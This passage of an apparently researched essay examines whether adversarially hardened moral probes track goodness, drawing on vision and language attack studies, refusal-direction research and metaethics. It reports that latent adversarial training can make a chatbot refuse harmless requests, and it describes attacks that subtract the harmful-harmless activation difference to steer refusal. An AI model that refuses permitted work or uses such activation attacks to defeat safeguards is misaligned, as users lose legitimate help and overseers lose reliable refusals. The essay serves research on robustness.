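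Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. When the limit was 0.4, 37% and 88% succeeded. Another version of the algorithm could change pixels by any amount but changed only about 26 of the 784, and it succeeded 55% of the time.

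On the digits that people had relabelled at the 0.4 limit, a network with ordinary training gave the new label 51% of the time. A network adversarially trained at a limit of 0.3 gave it 16% of the time, and Binary-ABS, another robust classifier, gave it 8% of the time. By the standard measure, which always counts the original label as correct, Binary-ABS was 60% accurate against attacks at the 0.4 limit.

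The most striking case is a network whose developers had proved that it would give the original label for at least 87% of test digits, whatever an attacker did within the 0.4 limit. On Tramèr and colleagues' 100 automatic alterations, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which was no longer right for most of the handmade digits.

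Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less, even on changes beyond the training limit. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 was already worse than an ordinary one on changes of 0.3 or more. These limits are much larger than those used for photographs, where the networks in earlier sections mostly withstood changes of around 8/255, or 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off in photographs once training is strong enough. They replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a total change of 19, while random noise of the same total size was imperceptible. Santurkar and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier only up to a distance of 3, so its readable images don't show that it had become too invariant.

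Training on both kinds of altered image can recover part of the loss. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) added 500 of the label-changing digits to adversarial training, with new labels from ten people. They tested the networks on Tramèr and colleagues' handmade digits.

| Training | Normal digits | Attacks that keep the label | Edits that change it |
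|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of altered digit together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The labels used for retraining had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network only on label-changing digits, its accuracy on normal digits was 95.0% if people had labeled the training digits and 7.9% if the labels came from the algorithm that made those digits.

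### Features that are too robust

It may seem odd that such a serious fault leaves test accuracy almost untouched. Tramèr and colleagues explain it with a model in which a hidden class $z=\pm1$ determines the true label. One feature, $x_1=z/2$, always reveals the class. Another, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class with probability

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1k\right)$$

In the real world, $k$ is large. At $k=100$, $x_2$ agrees with the class only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. But people who build datasets remove odd and ambiguous cases, which can make a weak association strong. If cleaning lowers $k$ to 1.2, $x_2$ agrees with the class 92% of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ then keeps its 92% accuracy under changes of up to 0.99 per feature, even though any change above 0.5 can reverse $x_1$ and therefore the true label. The test data were cleaned in the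 same way, so they contain few examples that would expose the classifier's reliance on $x_2$.

They call $x_2$ an overly robust feature. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be one, since it predicts 8s fairly well within the dataset but poorly among arbitrary images. Moral datasets go through similar cleaning. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed ordinary circumstances and dropped items on which workers disagreed, which probably removed many kind acts that sound terrible and many cruel acts that sound pleasant. If so, tone predicts the labels in ETHICS better than it predicts goodness in real life.

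When researchers know a property is irrelevant, they can vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before attacking them, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often than other hardened networks did. Those trained against large changes still did worse than an unhardened network.

### Lemma 4 and the choice of a perturbation set

A better measure of distance might seem to solve the problem. If a small distance always meant the same true label, the attacker could use every change within some limit without ever making a label wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input $x$, all inputs with the same label lie closer to $x$ than any input with a different label:

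$$\mathcal O(x_1)=\mathcal O(x)\neq\mathcal O(x_2)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\text{dist}(x,x_1)<\text{dist}(x,x_2)$$

They prove in Lemma 4 that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, we can classify any new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example, because every input is closer to inputs of its own class than to inputs of any other. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance as 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

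For goodness, this means that someone with an aligned distance could settle any moral question by comparing the act in question with one good act and one bad one. Familiar distances between texts are far from aligned. "I read her diary with her permission" and "I read her diary without her permission" differ by one word but have opposite labels. "She had told me I could look through her journal" shares few words with the first sentence but has the same label. Distances between a language model's embeddings may do better, but only to the extent that the model already represents the moral difference.

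Useful perturbation sets are still possible under the lemma, because a set can be safe without being complete. Correcting a typo or changing a stranger's name rarely affects whether an act is good, and we can recognize that without a theory of ethics. But building a set that contains every harmless change and no harmful one would require a perfect moral classifier. A narrow set may leave the probe sensitive to harmless changes outside it, while a broad set will include some edits that change whether the act is good, and training will teach the probe to ignore them. A second model could screen the edits, but the hardened probe would then inherit that model's classification of which edits make no moral difference.

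### Synonyms and antonyms

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) looked for the same trade-off in language models, calling the two faults fickleness and obstinacy. In their main task, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A fickleness attack could replace any number of words with synonyms. An obstinacy attack replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the model kept its old answer. In a related task, BERT was 97.6% confident that a question about the "sameness" of analogue and digital systems duplicated one about their difference.

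They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms during training and can certify the result. A2T is standard adversarial training. Their own method, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of edit. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
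| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| | SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| | A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| | Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| | SAFER | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| | A2T | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| | Balanced | 27.5 | 33.0 |

The trade-off is clear with SAFER but barely visible with A2T. In spotting duplicate questions, BERT even became less vulnerable to antonyms after A2T (36.3% against 44.9%). Chen and colleagues describe both methods as making models more obstinate, but their figures support this only for SAFER. Models trained with A2T were also less robust to synonyms than those trained with SAFER, so the harm may begin only when hardening goes further. The choice of synonyms may also be a cause. SAFER took them from the nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, which can include opposites, so some of the "synonyms" may have directly taught the models to ignore a reversal of meaning.

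The balanced method requires the network to represent a sentence's synonym version $x_f$ closer to the original $x$ than its antonym version $x_o$, by a margin $m$. It adds the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_f)+m-d(x,x_o)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two representations. This cut antonym attacks by about 40% and gave up some of the protection against synonyms. Training only a probe cannot move a frozen network's representations, though one could give the probe both versions with their correct labels. Antonyms are also an unreliable way to change a label. Chen and colleagues give the case of a speaker who proposes going out to have fun, where swapping "great" weather for "bad" leaves the conclusion untouched. Many moral reversals involve no antonym at all. "I took the last seat" becomes worse if one adds that a man on crutches was heading for it.

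### Reliance on backgrounds after adversarial training

Hardening can increase reliance on a rival concept even when no allowed edit changes the label. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, divide features into core ones, which determine the label, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. The damage an L2 attack can do to a linear model's prediction grows with the length of the model's weight vector, and sharing weight among features that usually agree makes that vector shorter. Suppose goodness, the core feature, and pleasantness, a spurious one, have almost the same value in nearly every text. A model with a weight of 1 on goodness has a weight vector of length 1. Putting 0.5 on each gives almost the same predictions with a length of 0.71, so hardening favours the mixture, as does an ordinary ridge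 penalty, even though pleasantness adds no information.

With an L∞ attack, both models have a norm of 1, and the advantage disappears. Moayeri and colleagues find that L∞ hardening increases reliance on spurious features only when they have a larger scale than the core features. Changes big enough to corrupt the core features are then too small to disrupt the spurious ones. In the opening example, tone is the larger-scale spurious feature and consent is the core feature.

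They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets against two ordinary ones. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Nine of the ten networks with L2 hardening lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than the ordinary networks did, as did five of the ten with L∞ hardening. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the network with the strongest L2 hardening lost 18.9%.

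The Waterbirds test is closer to a moral probe, because it trains only a linear layer on frozen features. The task is to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of the training pictures show the bird against its usual background. The accuracy gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than the ordinary network's in all ten networks with L2 hardening and in six of the ten with L∞ hardening. The linear layer was trained in the ordinary way, so the extra reliance on backgrounds came from the hardened network beneath it. A researcher who hardens an encoder to get readable gradients could therefore end up with a probe that relies more on a story's setting, and stories about hospitals or rescues might score well whatever the people in them do.

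The hardened networks' generally lower accuracy does not explain the result. Relative to their normal accuracy, they lost about as much as ordinary networks on images with added blur or noise, which damage object and background alike, but they lost more on photographs of household objects in unusual settings. Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 images so that colour predicted the class, which made ordinarily trained networks more accurate under attack. A moral probe's robustness is therefore weak evidence that it tracks goodness, since the robustness may come from another concept that also predicts the labels.

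### What happened to the refusal direction

No study appears to have compared a moral direction before and after hardening. The nearest evidence concerns refusal. A single direction in a chatbot's activations largely controls whether it declines harmful requests. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chatbot, one trained against attacks on the word vectors, and one trained against attacks on the fourth layer's activations. They subtracted the activations for 100 harmless instructions from those for 100 harmful ones and measured how much of the variation among these differences each main direction accounted for.

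| Version | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Attacks on word vectors | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Attacks on the fourth layer | 54% | 20% |

Hardening the inner layer changed how the network represents the difference between harmful and harmless instructions, and a second direction's share of that difference grew about fourfold. This direction could separate two reasons for refusing, or it could be a by-product of the attacks. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets and also differ in topic, so a request for an exploit script might be compared with one for health tips. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what their directions mean, and they tested only one model.

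Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, describe a change that is easier to interpret. Latent adversarial training can push harmless requests that merely sound harmful toward the harmful ones, and the chatbot then refuses them. "How do I kill a process on my computer?" is the sort of request at risk. Their attack subtracts the typical difference between harmful and harmless requests from a harmful request's activations:

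$$\hat H=H-\lambda\,M\odot\hat D$$

Here $\hat D$ is the average difference, $M$ selects the activations in which that difference is most consistent, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Training then requires the model to refuse anyway. The attacked activations look partly harmless, so a model that learns to refuse them is likely to start refusing harmless requests with similar activations. Yi and colleagues correct for this after training, using a linear classifier to detect the harmless requests likely to be refused and moving their activations back. A hardened moral probe could make a similar mistake by classifying a surgeon who cuts open a stranger's chest as doing something bad.

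Some of what a direction captures may come from the wording of the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction in a small OLMo-2 chatbot to the first words of the refusals it was trained on. When those refusals opened with the same phrase, the signal was concentrated in few directions. More varied openings spread it across more directions and made refusal harder to remove. Two networks could therefore refuse the same requests but have different refusal directions, just because one was trained on refusals that began with an apology.

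### One concept with several directions

All of this assumes that there is one right direction for a probe to find. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption. A direction that works in one context and fails in another may have picked up an artefact of the first, or the network may encode the same concept differently in the two contexts. In the second case, a method that uses only one direction discards part of the concept.

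Suppose good and bad acts lie at $\pm(1,2)$ in stories about families and at $\pm(1,-2)$ in stories about business. A single linear probe has to use the first number, because a positive second number marks good acts in family stories and bad acts in business stories. Every example is then 1 from the boundary. A separate probe for each context could use both numbers, which would raise the distance to 2.24. An L2 attack of size 1.5 defeats the single probe on every example and the context-specific probes on none.

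Karlekar and colleagues' method, CARE, learns a shared direction $\hat w_0$ and, for each context $z$, a second direction $\hat w_z^{\perp}$ at right angles to it:

$$\text{score}=\hat w_0\cdot h+\hat w_z^{\perp}\cdot h+b$$

When the context is unknown, one can use CARE's shared direction alone. The tests covered grammatical number, toxicity and harmful requests. In the harmful-request test, 95% of the harmful training prompts used role-play or similar disguises and 95% of the harmless ones were direct, and the test data reversed this pattern. On Gemma-2B, an ordinary probe's accuracy fell to 46.5%. Three methods that look for one direction valid in every context reached between 47.0% and 47.5%, while CARE's shared direction reached 81.5%.

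Adding the context-specific part lowered the accuracy to 43.4%, which counts against the idea that this part carries the concept. With so few disguised harmless prompts to learn from, the part may have learned the prompts' style instead. It was more useful for steering the model's behaviour, and it slightly improved the detection of grammatical number in GPT-2. To check what the extra directions can capture, Karlekar and colleagues planted known concepts in real activations and gave each example the direction belonging to the other context. Swapping the directions barely changed accuracy when the concept had only a shared direction, but lowered it sharply when the contexts encoded the concept in conflicting ways.

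They did not study adversarial training, but *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes adversarial robustness as a finer-grained form of training for invariance, with each small perturbation acting as an artificial context. Whether goodness has several directions is an open question. Reblitz-Richardson's six moral categories had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. If every pair had exactly that similarity, the direction closest to all six would have a similarity of 0.62 with each and capture 38% of each one's squared length. A hardened probe confined to that direction might keep what care and fairness share but lose much of what is specific to each.

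### The case for hardening

The opposite view is that ordinary probes rely so heavily on artefacts that removing some of them can only help. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, give good evidence of this heavy reliance. They trained linear probes on a ResNet-50 to detect 148 kinds of object. For each object, they then trained a second probe using 50 pictures that the first had wrongly accepted as its positive examples, so the second "horse" probe was never given a horse as a positive example. The second probes still detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the originals, and the two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of what the original probes had learned was evidently something other than the object.

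Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes built to ignore an object's position, and probes trained to respond to the part of the picture containing the object, consistently matched the intended concept more closely than probes without these constraints. The constraints are safe because a horse is still a horse wherever it appears in the picture. But they came from knowledge of the task rather than from an adversary.

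The differences that hardened networks ignore in their inner layers also seem more sensible. Feather and colleagues' metamers suggested this, and so does *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which changes images as much as possible while keeping a network's response the same. On average, other networks recognised the changed images from robust networks more often than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. Robust networks were much better at this than ordinary ones, so some of the agreement may come from blind spots that robust networks share. Tramèr and colleagues mention similar findings by others and see no conflict, because their own findings concern a classifier's final answers and not its inner layers. A hardened encoder could represent images more as people do while the classifier on top ignores a difference that matters.

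Hardening should help a moral probe when the attacker can alter the artefact but not the act. Suppose the attacker in the opening example can reverse the tone completely but cannot change consent. Any weight on tone then lowers the worst-case margin, so hardening removes it, and the resulting probe uses only consent and is right on every example. The data are the same, and only the perturbation set has changed. Whoever chose that set had to know in advance that consent matters and tone does not. That is easy to judge for a cheerfully written account of a theft, but harder for an account of someone cheerfully telling a widow that her husband has died, because there the tone is part of the act.

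## If people recognise the result as good, is it good?

In the last step of testing a moral probe, people read the optimised text and judge whether what it describes is good. Studies so far have used human judgement as the standard, and classifiers have fallen short of it. But a search that finds weaknesses in a classifier might also find weaknesses in human judgement, and vision experiments suggest that hardening the classifier makes this more likely.

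### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether changes optimised against a classifier also affect people. They used photographs of nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, birds and crabs, and four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at distances of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, they searched for pixel changes that would make the classifier give either any wrong answer or a particular one. The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of the nine animals.

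The researchers focused on changes with a distance of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and a change of 30, spread evenly, alters each colour value by about 8% of its range. Random changes of this size hardly affect people's accuracy. The supplement to a later version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives an error rate of 13.4% with random changes and 11.6% without.

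Changes optimised against the ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people, but changes optimised against the classifier trained at distance 3 made them choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the search aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal up to the same distance did not work, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

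At a distance of 20, the effect was much the same whether people saw the image for 100 or 800 milliseconds. But a reader would spend far longer than 800 milliseconds on a paragraph about a moral choice.

The classifier trained at distance 1 affected people less, and the one trained at 10 needed larger changes to have the same effect as the one trained at 3. This fits the earlier finding that gradients align best at moderate robustness. Misleading people still typically took about twice as large a change as misleading a second classifier of the same type.

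Such a test can easily overstate recognition. When the search started from random noise, people chose the target animal 70% of the time, more often than when it started from photographs. Yet for some animals, these images often looked unconvincing. Participants had to choose one of nine animals and could not answer "none of these", so a vague shape with ears might have been enough for "cat". Readers who have to choose which of several virtues a jumbled text displays could likewise agree on an answer without finding the text convincing.

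### Neurons and hardened networks

A year earlier, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, had compared hardened networks with single recording sites in a monkey's brain. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. For a site with response $r(x)$ to image $x$, they measured

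$$\tilde s(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\,|r(x+\delta)-r(x)|\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is how much the site's response normally varies from image to image. A value of 1 means that the worst change within distance $\varepsilon$ moves the response by as much as its ordinary variation.

Guo and colleagues could not compute the gradient of a monkey's brain, so they fitted a hardened network to the recordings, optimised images against it, and showed each image to the monkey for 100 milliseconds. They then refitted the network to the new responses and repeated the process over six days. Because the fitted network is imperfect, the neurons' true worst case must be at least as bad as the one measured.

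Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the 21 sites in the monkey. Units in two hardened networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's neurons.

At each of 17 sites, the researchers also altered photographs from the category that excited the site least, so that they excited it more. On average, a change of about 4 was enough to match the response to the category that normally excited the site most. With a change of 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for that category. But these "superstimuli" usually did not look like members of that category. So a very strong response from one detector, even a biological one, is weak evidence that its usual object is present.

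Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why perception seems stable when single neurons are not. Perception may be less stable than it seems, or the brain may correct individual errors by combining signals from many neurons. Gaziv and colleagues' results give some support to the first, although their largest image changes were much bigger than Guo and colleagues'. The correction may also be incomplete. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that subtle changes to ordinary visual scenes pushed the joint activity of many neurons in the same brain region toward patterns the experimenters had chosen.

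### A shared percept or a shared weakness

Gaziv and colleagues' results partly support the test. If a hardened classifier and a person both change their answer from "dog" to "cat" after the same small change to an image, they are probably responding to some of the same features. People's recognition of the classifier's optimised inputs is then stronger evidence about the classifier than a lucky resemblance would be. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found similar agreement among computer models of the visual brain. Changes optimised on ordinary models looked like noise, while those from hardened models carried over reliably to other models, especially hardened ones.

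The same results also suggest that a person's judgement is not independent of the classifier's. If the two share a weakness, optimising against the classifier can produce an input that misleads both, and the person's approval then adds little evidence that the result is good.

With pictures, it is hard to tell these possibilities apart. Guo and colleagues point out that beyond a distance of about 20, you can change what people see by pasting in another object, as Tramèr and colleagues did with a pineapple. Nobody would call that an illusion. If a photograph of a dog has been altered to show a cat's face, "cat" may be the right answer.

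The distinction is clearer in moral texts, because an act differs from the way someone describes it. Suppose a search starts from a story about a landlord who evicts a sick tenant. It might make the landlord cancel the tenant's debt instead, which changes the act. Or it might keep the eviction but make the landlord sound gentle and have the tenant thank him. Readers may approve of both versions, but in the second they may be responding to the tone.

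A little arithmetic shows how much a shared weakness matters. The odds that an approved text is good are

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{bad})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

Suppose half the texts describe good acts, and a panel approves 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Then 95% of approved texts are good. If a search replaces the bad texts with ones that happen to appeal to people, and the panel approves 60% of those, only 61% of approved texts are good. The panel's standards have not changed, but the cases are much harder. Fluent text from a hardened probe might win approval in this way, though gibberish from an ordinary probe rarely would.

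The forum discussion *[Link] Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* applies the monkey results to morality. One commenter there argues that if moral concepts in the brain are about as robust as visual ones, a machine could plausibly learn equally robust moral concepts. But the commenter also argues that if a powerful AI arranged someone's surroundings to excite that person's "virtue detector" neurons, the surroundings might feel extremely virtuous only to that person. Both arguments assume that moral concepts work like visual ones, which the monkey experiment did not test.

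The commenter also asks whether taking the median response of 100 people would cancel out individual weaknesses. It probably would if each weakness were specific to one person, as the superstimuli may be specific to one monkey's neurons. But Gaziv and colleagues' images affected people in general, and a larger panel does not remove a mistake that most of its members make.

### Can more training remove the squiggles?

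Zack Davis takes an encouraging view of these experiments in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on what adversarial examples imply for AI alignment. Davis considers a classifier robust if any change to the input that alters its answer would also alter a person's. Gaziv and colleagues found roughly this, and Davis concludes that their hardened classifiers come close to recognising the same animals that people do.

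The title refers to a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how far ordinary machine learning can be trusted. Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent, the standard training method, might one day produce human-level thinking, but he expected "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned. These are inputs that look typical of the training data but get an answer the system's designers would reject. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them all. He argued that an optimiser strong enough to reproduce a human concept in such detail would be too powerful for anyone to assume it had no aims of its own.

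Christiano thought a less pessimistic explanation was more likely. Getting every altered image right probably takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right, and with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis, who says he is no expert, regards Gaziv and colleagues' results as a clue in Christiano's favour. The results show that hardening can bring a classifier's decisions closer to people's, but the experiment tested only changes that the search found, so squiggles may remain. Salvatore and colleagues' later work suggests that many do, since the images that even their most robust networks confidently assigned to a class were far more varied than photographs of that class.

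But Davis also argues that a function that judges actions correctly "virtually all of the time" on ordinary inputs may still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search, because the search can find the exceptions. The same holds for a panel of readers. If the readers misjudge one text in 10,000, ordinary testing will rarely reveal the error, but a search can routinely produce such texts.

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and philosophy, replied that adversarial training needs two things that are missing for values. One is a limit on what the adversary may do. In vision, researchers can limit how far an altered image may be from the original. But Dai is concerned about a superintelligent AI that optimises the whole world for a learned measure of goodness, and nobody can assume that it will make only small changes.

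The other is a source of correct labels. Dai does not think one can label a situation by copying the label of a nearby one that people have already judged. Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4 supports this doubt, since a distance measure that always made such copying safe would amount to a perfect moral classifier. Asking people about each new situation would be slow and expensive, and their answers could be wrong, because people's values may have adversarial examples of their own. Dai cites Gaziv and colleagues' results as evidence that people are not perfectly robust, so the experiment that encourages Davis also counts against relying on human labels.

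The first difficulty is smaller for a laboratory test of a moral probe. Researchers can restrict the search to short texts and stop it at any time, and a failure produces a misleading paragraph rather than a badly arranged world. The difficulty with labels remains, and Dai thinks that solving it will require progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it reaches correct answers. His proposal is far from a usable procedure, but it identifies a need that a larger panel or a stronger attack cannot meet.

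Another commenter on Davis's essay doubts that most real categories have boundaries simple enough for a robust classifier. For example, a tiny change to a business plan can occasionally decide whether the business succeeds. Someone points out in reply that a complicated boundary still exists, and that failure to learn it may reflect the limits of current tools. Moral boundaries seem to have some of this complexity. Whether it is kind to tell a friend the truth can depend on whether the friend already knows a single fact.

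### If "good" names a natural property

Dai's worry assumes that people can be wrong about what is good. Whether they can, and how, depends on what "good" means. In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that moral words get their meaning in much the same way as scientific ones. People used the word "water" long before they knew any chemistry. It still referred to H₂O, because that was the substance they drank, washed in and corrected each other for misidentifying.

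Boyd's theory is that a term refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. Philosophers call this causal regulation. Boyd thought that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, together with whatever makes them support one another. For instance, friendship makes cooperation easier, and cooperation helps friendships last. People learn about this cluster through experience, including the experience of societies that failed to meet those needs.

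On this account, recognising a text as good is like recognising gold by its colour. The colour is evidence, because gold itself influenced how people learned to use the word. But pyrite looks similar, and a search optimised for shiny yellow objects will find plenty of it. Even if a whole panel approved of an optimised text, evidence that the act it describes doesn't meet people's needs could show that the panel was wrong, just as a chemical test can show that a shiny yellow rock isn't gold.

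Boyd's theory concerns language, and when it is applied to a moral probe, it is not obvious whether the probe's scores are about goodness or approval. Training ties the scores to labels, which in ETHICS reflect what workers and Reddit voters approved of. If approval generally follows goodness, then both regulate the scores, but approval does so more directly. A frozen probe also stops learning when training ends, whereas people can keep correcting their use of a word. Hardening adds another round of correction, but only for errors that the perturbation set exposes, and usually with labels from the same people.

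### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged Boyd's account in a series of papers in the early 1990s, including "New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth" (1991). They adapted a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water", but most readers conclude that the word means something different there. If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local says "water is XYZ", they are not disagreeing.

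On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do. They judge actions and institutions with these words, and they normally do what they consider right. But different properties regulate the use of the words on the two planets. Suppose that on Earth the property is how well an act's consequences serve people, and on Twin Earth it is whether the act conforms to certain duties, perhaps because people there feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do. A visitor from Earth says that breaking a promise to save five people is right, and a local says that it is wrong.

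If Boyd is correct, this should be like the case of water, with each speaker saying something true about a different property. Horgan and Timmons think it plainly isn't, because the two speakers seem to disagree about what is right, and learning which properties regulate their words would not end the argument. They conclude that causal regulation does not fix the meaning of moral words.

Defenders of causal accounts can reply that the two speakers might disagree about what to do even if their words refer to different properties. They can also question the intuition itself, as Janice Dowell does in "The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth" (2016). She argues that knowing English gives people some authority about what English words mean, but not about what words mean in the language of an imaginary planet.

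The dispute affects how one should describe a hardened probe. Suppose hardening moves a probe from tracking kindness to tracking applause. On a purely causal view, the probe's score is now about applause and may be perfectly accurate. Readers who deny that high-scoring optimised texts are good don't contradict the score, because hardening has changed what it is about.

If Horgan and Timmons are right, a moral judgement's role in deciding what to do matters more than the property it tracks. A hardened reward model has something like that role when its scores determine which responses a chatbot learns to give, so it makes sense to call it a moral error when the model rewards applause. A probe that only reads activations doesn't guide any decisions, so it is less clear that its score is a moral judgement.

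### Considered judgement

Other philosophers tie goodness directly to human attitudes. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, chiefly that we imagine as fully as possible what it would be like. Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) appealed to the reactions of an imaginary observer who is impartial and knows all the relevant facts.

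On accounts like these, the right kind of response from people makes something good, and is not just evidence that it is good. Such a response takes more than a glance. A reader who approves of the gentle landlord may change their mind after imagining the tenant's first night on the street, and the later judgement should count for more because it is closer to the ideal one.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set aside moral judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Researchers could check a panel for all of these conditions. It is harder to ensure that the panel knows every relevant fact, especially when the text omits some of them.

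This makes Gaziv and colleagues' results less directly threatening to a moral test, since their participants had under a second to look. A commenter discussing the monkey study similarly suggests that neural networks resemble a person's split-second judgement more than their considered one. People who have time to deliberate can notice that a warm tone has influenced them and correct for it.

However, deliberation can make an error worse. A clever argument for a bad conclusion may convince a careful reader more than a hurried one. If the optimised text contains reasons as well as events, the search can exploit how people reason. Asking people to think for longer would then expose them more to the argument without necessarily bringing their judgement closer to the ideal.

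Horgan and Timmons came to favour a different view, that moral judgements are real beliefs but do not describe moral properties. If they are right, there is no property of goodness for a panel to detect. Its members can still revise their judgements when they learn more facts or notice an inconsistency, so considered approval counts for more than a first reaction. But if two careful panels disagree about the same text, no discovery about what "good" refers to would settle the disagreement. On Boyd's account, such a discovery could settle it, and might show that both panels were wrong.

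## How could the test be run on a moral probe?

No published study appears to have hardened a moral probe and then optimised text or images against it, although several come close. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*, trained a moral classifier on CLIP's text embeddings and applied it to photographs, without hardening it or optimising anything against it. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, hardened CLIP's image encoder and optimised pictures against it, but toward captions rather than moral scores. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, measured how well moral probes withstand random rather than adversarial noise in the activations. Published methods cover every step of the full experiment, so a design could combine them.

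### Three probes

CLIP is a practical choice of network because hardened versions of both its encoders already exist. LEAF's hardened text encoder for CLIP ViT-L/14 is public. But CLIP is not especially good at moral sentences. Jeong and colleagues' classifiers got 74% to 79% of the ETHICS commonsense items right, while the best language model in their comparison got about 90%.

All three probes are linear and train on the same short ETHICS items:

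- The ordinary probe reads the original text encoder and has a well-tuned ridge penalty.
- The head-hardened probe reads the same frozen encoder, but during training an attacker puts the most damaging one-character typo into each sentence.
- The encoder-hardened probe has ordinary training but reads LEAF's encoder.

If the attacker follows LEAF's rule against creating new English words, both hardened probes face the same kind of attack. Copying the ordinary probe's weights onto LEAF's encoder without retraining also helps, because any difference in the optimised text would then come from the encoder alone. The copied weights should still work, because LEAF keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones.

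Before optimising any text, researchers should check that the hardening worked. *Robustness in Both Domains* trains with a fast attack, which takes about 3 seconds for 128 sentences, and tests with a more thorough one called Charmer, which takes about 118 seconds. Training with the fast attack gave almost the same robustness as training with Charmer (59.8% against 60.2% accuracy under attack). A moral probe could likewise be trained with the fast attack and tested with Charmer. The image experiments with linear heads make it quite likely that Charmer will fool the head-hardened probe as often as the ordinary one. If it does, the text optimised for the hardened probe is not evidence about hardening.

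### The search

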